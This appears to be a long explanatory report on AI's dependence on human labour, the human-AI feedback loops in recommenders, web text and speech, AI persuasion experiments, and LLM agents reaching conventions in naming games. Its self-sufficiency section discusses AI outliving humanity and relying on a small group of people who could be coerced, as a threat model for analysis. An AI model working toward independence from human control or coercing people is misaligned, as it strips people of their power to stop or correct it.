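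Cotra defines three milestones for any industry by asking what would happen if the people or the AI were removed. AI reaches "adequacy" when some output would continue without any people, "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. In chess, for example, a computer now plays no better with a human partner.

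Cotra thinks that AI research has probably not reached adequacy. She expects that if agents replaced every researcher, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she is not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still make slow progress over years. No company has much reason to find out, since it would have to hand its research to agents that could barely do it. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

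Her METR colleagues' findings seem to have made the matter more urgent for her. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes her as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But research can accelerate dramatically while AI remains below adequacy, as farming did. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

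Anthropic's workplace data suggest that human attention now limits what its agents do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Some of that waiting may come from sessions left open while people were away, so it doesn't measure how valuable the input was. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* offers better evidence, describing human code review as the new constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI made four-fifths of a job instantaneous and people still did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only five times faster.

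People are doing a smaller share of the work at Anthropic even as the company employs more of them. Rai reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, while the company's headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical staff, and that managers now look more for judgment and autonomy. We would expect this if people were moving towards the parts of research that AI does worst. That shift would also make them harder to replace, at least until AI learned those parts too.

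### Money, chips and electricity

The money for AI systems comes from customers and investors. According to the German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie*, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier, and raised another $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. The article also cites data from Ramp, a provider of company credit cards, in which 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's customers are not representative of the whole economy, but if the real figure is close to this, a fairly small number of executives could greatly reduce AI companies' income by cancelling their contracts.

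The share of this income that comes from people is not obviously shrinking. Businesses that buy AI expect to sell something with its help, and most of those chains of sales end with a household or a government. AI agents could buy more from one another in future, but today the companies that run them pay for what they buy. Each dollar does now take less human work to earn. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 86-fold, by Rai's account, between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue per employee rose roughly 17-fold at most.

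AI needs money to pay for physical things, above all the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips it takes to train a large model. Google designs some of its own AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC remains the bottleneck in making them, Cotra says, and AI companies are already straining its capacity. TSMC still needs thousands of specialists to run and repair its machines. AI helps with more of the design work, but this barely reduces the need for people in the factories.

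Electricity needs a similar chain of workers to build and run power stations and maintain the lines. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged in September 2025 that the growth in computing, energy use and investment could continue until 2030. Epoch listed shortages of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood, and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might not. People influence all of these, but the forecast is about whether they will supply enough, not whether AI could supply itself.

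No one appears to have counted how many people AI depends on. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power plants, and record which tasks are done by people and which by robots. Without such a map, we can't tell whether chip-making, power generation or construction is becoming less dependent on people. A smaller workforce doesn't settle this, because a factory may employ half as many people as before and still be unable to run without them.

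### Could AI maintain its own machines?

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a demanding definition of self-sufficiency in Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems, together with its chips, power plants and robots, would qualify if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first it might multiply by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them.

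Cotra thinks AI could stop needing humans within five years, and that this is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. They discussed their disagreement in an interview with the editor Clara Collier (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*).

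They disagree less about software than you might think from these numbers. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but his reporting on robots makes him doubt that it would have enough capable ones. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where Starship's small delivery robots were bringing students their lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he can't name any technical breakthrough that they lacked.

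**Hands.** Cotra says factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. She suspects the main problem is their brains, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Lee emphasizes the bodies more. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Collier mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we don't even have the sensors to record the data a robot could learn such skills from. Others reply that robots may not need to copy human touch, since self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for the limits of their cameras.

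To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask a skilled person to repair a pump by operating today's robots by remote control. If the person succeeded, the robots' hands would be good enough for that job and the software would be what's lacking. If the person failed, better software alone probably wouldn't help. Lee concedes that hands need not be perfect. With many cheap, reliable robots, people could redesign machines to have larger knobs. Hands are therefore a weaker obstacle than they first appear, though a great many machines would need redesigning.

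**Repair.** If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, production doubled every year and none wore out, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra's ten years would therefore be enough if AI could manage with about 10 million bodies. Lee's figure is 100 million to a billion, which he expects would take 10 to 20 years to reach from a working prototype. He thinks nobody has built that prototype yet.

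Lee's more important point is that robots wear out. He imagines one whose elbow motor fails after a week. If another robot needs one day to fix it, including the work of making the new motor, repairs take up a seventh of all robot labour. If the job takes seven days, the robots spend all their time repairing each other and have none left for power stations or chips. A robot population can grow without people only if each repair takes less labour than a robot does between breakdowns. In the earlier equations, this helps determine whether *a*, the rate at which AI would grow alone, is negative or positive.

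More intelligent software could make robots more careful and repairs faster, which would help on both sides of this calculation. But we can learn little from production figures about how long the robots last, so Lee is right that a steep rise in robot sales would not settle the question.

**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

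Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or that AI may become general enough to work it out from textbooks and by trial and error. The first reply seems stronger to us for the near future, since experts would still be there to correct mistakes during training. Trial and error would be much riskier if people were suddenly removed, because the existing chips would be ageing while the AI learned to make new ones.

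Whether companies will do this training depends on what it would earn them. Lee doubts that replacing the staff with AI would speed up a chip factory much, and suspects its routine tasks are mostly automated already. Collier points out that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build new factories outside Taiwan. If AI could do their jobs, companies could open more factories, and Lee agrees that this would be profitable.

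**Supply chains.** Automating a chip factory is easier to imagine than automating every mine and workshop that supplies it. Lee's examples of work that is hard to automate include climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but if the remaining 1% needs a person, someone has to be there. Cotra, however, expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks at around the same time, much as LLMs learned to program, converse and write essays together.

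Whether companies would automate the last 1% of work seems to us to be the crux, because AI systems can't be self-sufficient without it. A company can get most of the savings from automation when machines do 95 or 99% of the work, and keeping the last worker may then be cheaper than building a robot for that worker's odd jobs. Cotra expects companies to race to automate the rest once AI can do it, because full automation would be faster and cheaper. That is plausible for AI research, where a person who has to approve each step can hold up thousands of agents, but less plausible for work on telephone poles.

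Two points support Cotra's view. First, an AI population that had lost its people would not have to make a profit or keep up today's output. It could abandon most of the economy, run fewer chips and accept very inefficient repairs, provided that it made slightly more than it wore out. Second, it might not need humanoid robots. Cotra gives some weight to a path on which highly intelligent AI first directs people and robots in laboratory research, then uses the results to build tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Evidence about robot elbows has very little bearing on that path. Lee thinks that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to survive without people, but that it might need decades to develop it.

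The physical evidence better supports Lee's side of the argument about ten years. But his 50-year median is based largely on how slowly earlier robots spread, and those robots did not have highly capable AI working on their design and repair. Someone who agrees with Cotra about how much AI research will speed up should give that record less weight.

### Fewer people, or less skilled ones

Cotra and Lee both expect AI's need for people to weaken long before it ends. Cotra suggests tracking how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AI systems and how much those people have to know. She describes a future in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

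Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the physical work. Lee expects at least millions, because the jobs that need people are scattered across the world. The number affects how much power people would keep. Tens of millions of workers could stop AI by refusing to cooperate, and no one could easily coerce or replace them all. Cotra warns that if AI needed only a thousand people, it could rely on a small group who were willing to help or could be forced to.

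The change may also be hard to see as it happens. Cotra expects a period when robots are common, people do only occasional tasks, and nobody knows whether those people are still indispensable. Meanwhile, she would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots factories make, and whether general-purpose robot software from companies such as Google DeepMind keeps improving. If that software stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot path.

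Lee would watch how much robots cost and how easily their owners can repair them. He treats humanoid robots as an early warning. If specialised machines improve quickly but few companies buy humanoids, he would conclude that people still do something essential that the specialised machines don't. If companies use humanoids for a growing share of all jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100% after a decade or so. Cotra would also count progress by specialised robots, as long as machines of any kind keep taking over tasks in the mines, factories and power stations on which AI depends.

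## How does AI change the society it learns from?

Some of what AI learns about people may result from its own influence on them. Suppose a video site recommends a clip about beekeeping and a user watches it. The site's next model treats the view as evidence that she is interested in beekeeping, but she may have clicked only because the clip was at the top of the page.

The human-AI feedback loop, as Pedreschi and colleagues call it, runs from choices to data, from data to a model, and from the model back to choices. Its strength is roughly the product of the strengths of these three links, so if any link fails, there is no loop.

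A feedback loop between AI and society can exist and make very little difference if it is weak. Suppose a new chatbot uses the word "meticulous" twice as often as the previous one, a rise of 100%. People who read its answers start using the word 20% more, and the next chatbot, trained partly on what they write, picks up half of that increase, or 10%. The following round adds another 1%, so even after many rounds the total is only about 1.11 times the original rise. If 90% came back each time instead of 10%, the total would eventually be ten times the original rise.

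### Recommenders

In an online shop, the feedback loop between customers and the recommender can in principle complete a cycle within days. A customer buys a tent, the shop records the sale, and after the next round of training the recommender shows her sleeping mats. If she buys one, that sale becomes data too. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that a platform can retrain such a model with little or no human oversight. But outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their models, so they can't say whether a cycle takes an hour or a month.

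Much of the trouble starts when a system's choices shape the data it learns from. The shop collects much more data about the items it shows a customer than about the ones it doesn't. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which a similar gap has serious results. Each day, a program sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers report the crimes they discover there, and the program uses those reports to send them back. In the long run, the simulated pattern of crime looks unrealistic compared with historical records. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes the program less likely to send officers to a district as they discover crimes there, which would weaken the loop but not eliminate it.

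*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shopping recommenders that start from Amazon data and learn repeatedly from new purchases. Each customer's purchases became more varied, but purchases as a whole became less varied, and demand concentrated on a few popular items. To see how both can happen, suppose ten readers each buy one book, all by different authors, and then a recommender leads them all to buy the same bestseller by an eleventh author. Each reader has now bought books by two authors instead of one, but a single author accounts for half of all sales.

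The Amazon data are real, but the later rounds of shopping and retraining were simulated. On real platforms, researchers can observe what people actually do, but the AI's effect is often hard to isolate. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for using physics to study society, describes recommenders, navigation apps and chatbots as large-scale interventions that often have no untreated control group. If nearly every driver in a city uses a navigation app, it is hard to find out what traffic would be like without it.

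### Chatbots

The loop through a chatbot has the same links, but it is slower and loses more information. A user decides what to ask and which parts of the answer to keep. The developer can use her ratings in its next update, but a text that includes parts of the answer may take a year to reach a new model. She may never publish the text, the developer may filter it out, or the model may learn the task from automated checks instead.

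The loop can also weaken because people stop contributing. Han and colleagues note that people's incentives to put effort into producing good data can change over time. A gardener who used to answer strangers' questions about beans may stop when the strangers all ask ChatGPT instead. AI would then be reducing the supply of its own future training data, without anyone copying its habits.

Within a single conversation, AI and its users influence each other quickly but unequally. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examines style in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, across eight languages. The models adapted to their users' style far more than people normally adapt to each other's, while the users adapted to the chatbot about as much as they would to another person. The models' adaptation has no lasting effect on them, because a chat by itself leaves their parameters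 unchanged, whereas users may carry a new word into their next conversation.

### How much of the web AI writes

A chatbot's output is most likely to reach later models through the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

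These figures depend on AI-text detectors, which make mistakes. Visokay and colleagues estimated how often their detectors mislabel human writing as AI by running them on pages from before 2022, when hardly any text came from AI. They used labelled texts to estimate how much AI writing the detectors miss, then corrected the totals for both kinds of error.

A human-AI loop would make this correction harder. If people start to write more like ChatGPT, a detector tested on older human writing will mistake more human writing for AI. The model allows error rates to change after the test period, which should help, but nobody has a large sample of recent web pages that were certainly written by humans.

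Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives lower figures, although it uses one of the same detectors. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), Pew found strong signs of AI authorship in around 10% of the pages it sampled in July 2026. The gap probably exists partly because Visokay and colleagues also count pages that AI only edited. Pew also does not correct its figures for the detector's errors. Pew sampled only English pages, which makes the gap more puzzling because Visokay and colleagues find more AI text in English than in other languages. The true share is therefore rather uncertain, but both studies show it was substantial by summer 2026.

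New pages contain more AI text than old ones. In the July 2026 sample, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite found the share of new articles, blog posts and listicles written mainly by AI had stayed near 50% for more than a year.

Despite Graphite's plateau, the overall share of AI text keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. If the AI share of all new pages were constant and pages replaced one another at a steady rate, this rise would gradually slow, but Visokay and colleagues find that it has sped up. The extra growth probably comes from kinds of pages that Graphite doesn't count, or from people using AI to edit pages they would otherwise have written themselves.

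Much of the AI text online comes from obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. In the least connected group, which includes the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, 27.5% of pages contained AI text. In the most connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, 11.6% did. So although a quarter of all pages contain AI text, the share among the pages people read is smaller. A developer who favours well-known sites when choosing training data would also collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

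Researchers have adopted AI for writing too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which found that AI had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. Another analysis, of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, estimated that the share of AI-modified text had reached 22% in computer science and 9% in mathematics.

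AI text wouldn't exist without AI, so a shared cause can't account for it. But these counts don't show whether AI has changed what people write without its help.

### Words that people picked up

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for such changes in news writing. He gave OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021, up to 100,000 in each language, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. He then counted how often the 20 words the model overused most in each language appeared in news published before and after ChatGPT's release.

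Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, use of the overused words rose by an average of 15.1% across the 34 languages. Use of comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally, fell by 4.5%. The change in the overused words varied widely by language, from an 88.9% rise in Romanian to declines in eight languages.

A shared cause could explain part of this, because the earlier period covers the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers wrote about different topics. The comparison words help rule this out, though a change of topic may affect them differently. For ten languages, Juzek also had data back to 2012, and the increase after 2022 was larger than the earlier shifts. But even if ChatGPT caused the whole increase, we can't tell whether journalists learned the words from it or pasted in its text.

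Unscripted speech gets around this problem, because a person talking on a podcast can't paste in a word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to April 2026. It now covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, screened to remove monologues and scripted talk.

They measured how strongly OpenAI's models prefer each word by asking them to polish human texts and noting which words the models added. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. For each preferred word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mixture's frequency tracked the preferred word's frequency before ChatGPT's release, then used the mixture's later frequency to estimate how often the preferred word would have been used without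 ChatGPT.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The share was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed statistical significance, and slightly below the estimate in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the models preferred most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

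It is possible but unlikely that podcast guests talk this way because the podcasts began to invite more academics. Such a change would have had to begin at about the time ChatGPT came out and favour the same words. Yakura and colleagues tested for general trends by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no similar rise. The effect was also strongest for the words most typical of ChatGPT, and removing the podcasts that used "delve" most often made almost no difference.

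They also ran a randomized experiment, which rules out a shared cause. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed the pattern.

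People pick up words from each other to a similar extent, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots influence speech more than people do. Chatbots are unusual because a few models talk to so many people. The experiment measured the effect after a few minutes, while the podcast data cover years. Together, the experiment and podcast data make a strong case that AI changes how some people speak, but the size of the change in ordinary conversation is much less certain.

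A smaller study by another group, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), gives weaker support. It compared 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts before and after 2022. Use of 20 AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average, while use of their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, but from only about 31 uses to 50, and the difference was not statistically significant.

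Anderson and colleagues used the same number of episodes from each podcast in both periods, which avoids comparing different shows. But some shows became much longer. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so a habit of his or his guests' could account for some of the rise. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise.

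### Opinions and donations

Chatbots can also change people's opinions, which matters more than a new word. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. Their chat partner, either an AI model or a person, tried to persuade them, and they were not told which it was. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

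In the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary online workers managed about 5 points. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, reached about 8, even though they had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing. Practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place then brought 43 of the debaters to nearly 10 points.

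The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied with almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

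In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased it by about 7 pence.

A shared cause can't explain these results, because a computer assigned the partners at random. It is less certain how far they apply elsewhere. The participants had agreed to take part in paid research, and the opinion chats typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend on a stranger's political message. In an election, both sides could use AI, and some of the effects might cancel out.

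Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants to rate the policy statements again, and 2,782 did. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

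This decay matters as much to the feedback loop as the AI's advantage over debaters does. If a person almost returns to her old opinion within a year, what she writes after that will pass on little of the AI's influence. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

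### Wide use and dependence

Pew Research Center reports that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily. In October 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In July 2026, 22% of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey reported using AI.

These figures show how many people AI could influence, but not how many depend on it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe counts as one user, and so does a company that has built its customer service around the same model. The first can open a cookbook instead, but the second may have nobody left who can answer the phones. The Census figure likewise counts a bakery whose owner occasionally drafts an email with AI the same as a software firm whose agents write most of its code.

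To measure dependence on AI, we have to see what happens when people lose access to it. An early case occurred in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries.

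Their first paper, from 2023, covered more than 8,000 programmers and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Meanwhile, searches for ways around the block increased, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A 2024 paper covered more than 36,000 people and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

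The fall of one half is the better-known result, but the later paper makes it hard to treat as the general effect of losing ChatGPT. A shared cause is not very likely in either case, since the ban was sudden and the other countries provide a comparison, but events specific to Italy that week could still have affected the results.

The quick recovery in the first paper also has two possible explanations. The programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, which would mean they had hardly depended on it. Or they may have regained access through Tor or similar tools, which would mean they depended on it enough to go to some trouble to get it back, and that part of the lost output was the time they spent doing so. Because some people got around the block, it is better evidence of how quickly people can do that than of how well they would manage without AI.

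The evidence also dates from a time when ChatGPT was only four months old and few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Most programmers had learned to work without it and would have remembered how. An equally long interruption today would also stop agents that carry out whole tasks, and would affect people who have never worked without AI. We expect it would do more damage, although people could switch to competing models if only one company's service failed.

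### Has anyone measured the whole circle?

According to Pedreschi and colleagues, to measure the loop fully, researchers would have to record what the model recommended, how people reacted, and how the platform retrained the model on those reactions at each turn. The available data usually contain only people's choices, without the recommendations that came before them. Platforms own the rest of the data and rarely publish it.

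The history of "delve" is perhaps the closest anyone has come to observing AI and society influence each other. According to Yakura and colleagues, the word's use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of their data, it was 15% below the level they would have expected without ChatGPT in science and technology podcasts, and 30% below in business podcasts. Meanwhile, journalists and social media users had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped adding it.

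The models changed people's speech, people noticed, OpenAI changed the models, and people's speech changed again. Yakura and colleagues believe that OpenAI was reacting to the attention, which would complete the loop. This is plausible, but they did not observe the company's decisions. The influence also took a different route from the one in Pedreschi and colleagues' diagram. On that route, podcasts would enter the training data and make the next model say "delve" more often. Here, public embarrassment seems to have led OpenAI to make the model say it less. If so, the loop corrected the change instead of amplifying it.

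Speakers may have dropped "delve" because they met it less often in AI text, or because they did not want to sound like ChatGPT. To separate these causes, researchers could check whether speakers have also dropped words that newer models stopped using but nobody mocked, and whether they have dropped mocked words that the models still use. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" would be worth checking, since they have remained more common in podcasts than expected.

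Yakura and colleagues conclude that human and machine culture now form "a single, integrated system". Their evidence strongly supports the link from AI to speech. For the link back to AI, they rely mainly on the fact that developers train models on human language. But none of the studies of words or opinions measures how much of AI's influence on people returns in a later model. In the invented example, we would have an estimate of the 20% but not of the half that the next chatbot picks up, so we couldn't say whether the loop multiplies a change by 1.1 or by ten.

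An online shop could measure this feedback by randomly dividing customers into two groups, each with its own recommender. One recommender would learn from the purchases of the customers it advises, and the other only from a third group that sees no recommendations. Any difference that grew between the first two groups over the year would come from the first recommender learning from customers it had influenced. This would be much harder to measure for chatbots, because their users mix with everyone else online. A woman who has never used ChatGPT may write "meticulous" in a blog post because she heard it from a podcast host who picked it up from ChatGPT.

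## What happens when AI systems communicate with one another in experiments?

AI systems can influence each other through people, as when a word spreads from ChatGPT to a podcast and then into a later model's training data. They can also influence each other with no person in between. One agent can send another a message or leave a file for it to find. A developer can also train one model on text that another wrote. Of these, only training has a lasting effect on the model itself.

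Researchers have studied all of these channels in small, artificial experiments. Unlike someone observing society, an experimenter can run the same group hundreds of times, remove one link and see what changes.

### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, two players gain points if they independently choose the same name for something, and lose points if they don't. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of LLM agents play it in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a fixed list. Before choosing, an agent sees a record of its own last few encounters, including both players' choices and the points it won or lost, but nothing about the rest of the group. Agents gain points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across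 the whole group.

The group nevertheless tends to settle on one name. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and each agent uses whichever name it heard from most of its last five partners. If 55% of the group say A, the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners said A is about 59%. So after everyone has had five new encounters, about 59% of the group say A. After further rounds of five encounters, that share rises to 67%, 80%, 94% and nearly 100%. LLM agents don't follow exactly this rule, but their choices can build on an early lead in the same way.

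Ashery and colleagues found that groups can settle on one name more often than the other even when their members, tested alone, choose evenly. An agent tested alone starts with an empty memory, so the test doesn't show how it reacts to earlier matches, and that reaction may favour one name. Suppose that after a failed match, an agent that said B says B again 60% of the time, but an agent that said A repeats it only 50% of the time. Each failed match then raises the number of agents saying B by 0.1 on average, which over many rounds leads most groups to settle on B.

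Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, explored the effect with four models and eleven pairs of words. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory. After checking that simulations using these probabilities closely matched direct runs of the models, they used them to simulate thousands of agents with little compute. Interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' existing preference and sometimes reversed it. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

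Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the result, while in a large one the luck averages out and the word that the agents' reactions favour wins every time. In one case, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Agreement was common, but large Llama groups sometimes never settled on either word.

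A group that has agreed on the name A can still switch to another name. Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which used a new name regardless of what their partners said. When there were enough of these agents, the whole group adopted the new name. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, cites this as evidence that minorities can influence what AI groups decide.

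The invented majority-of-five rule shows why the size of the minority matters so much. If 10% of the agents always say B, fewer than 1% of the others will have heard B from at least three of their last five partners, so B's share rises to about 11% and stops. If 25% always say B, about 10% of the others switch, and B's share rises to 33%, then 40%, 49%, 61% and 78%, until soon everyone says B. The tipping point under this rule is about 16.5%. Real LLM agents have different tipping points because they react differently to their memories, and the size of minority needed varied a great deal from model to model.

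### The majority force

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) describes an experiment in which agents choose between two opinions. Half of the agents start with each opinion. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree.

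The opinions are labeled with meaningless letters, such as "k" and "z", because models are strongly biased toward some meaningful words over others. Even with letters, the program had to swap the labels at random to cancel a slight bias toward one of them. When the options were "yes" and "no", the bias toward "yes" was so strong that swapping the labels no longer gave a clear result.

Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, meaning the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone opposes the first opinion, to 1, when everyone supports it. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is approximately

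P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They call β the majority force. If β is zero, every choice is a coin toss. If β is very large, agents almost always join the majority, however small its lead.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 agents support A and 40 support B, so *m* is 0.2. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing A. If every agent updated this way, A's supporters would fall from 60 to 55, and its lead would eventually disappear. With a force of 2, the chance is 69%, and A's supporters would rise from 60 to 69, then 82, 93 and 97, before leveling off at about 98.

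The threshold is β = 1. For a small lead m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each round of updates multiplies the lead by about β.

Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to align with the average direction of all the others. Heat makes the atoms flip at random. Above a certain temperature, these flips keep the atoms from lining up, so the material has no overall magnetism. Below that temperature, the atoms line up. The majority force β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature, so a group of agents with a low β resembles a hot magnet. The resemblance is only mathematical, but it lets researchers apply decades of results about magnets to groups of agents.

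Complete agreement requires a β greater than 1. In the example with β = 2, about two of the 100 agents stray from the majority at any moment. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent strays with a probability of about e^(−2β), so about N × e^(−2β) agents stray in a group of N. This number falls to one when β = ½ ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the random fluctuations of the group's opinion. The threshold is about 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A group becomes unanimous quickly when β is above the threshold, but below it the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the group, so in practice a large group never becomes unanimous.

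Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most of the models the measured force gets weaker as the list of opinions gets longer. The group limit is the size at which the force falls below the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues estimate it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. When they started with a group of 150 Llama agents and split any group whose members disagreed, the groups got smaller until their members could agree.

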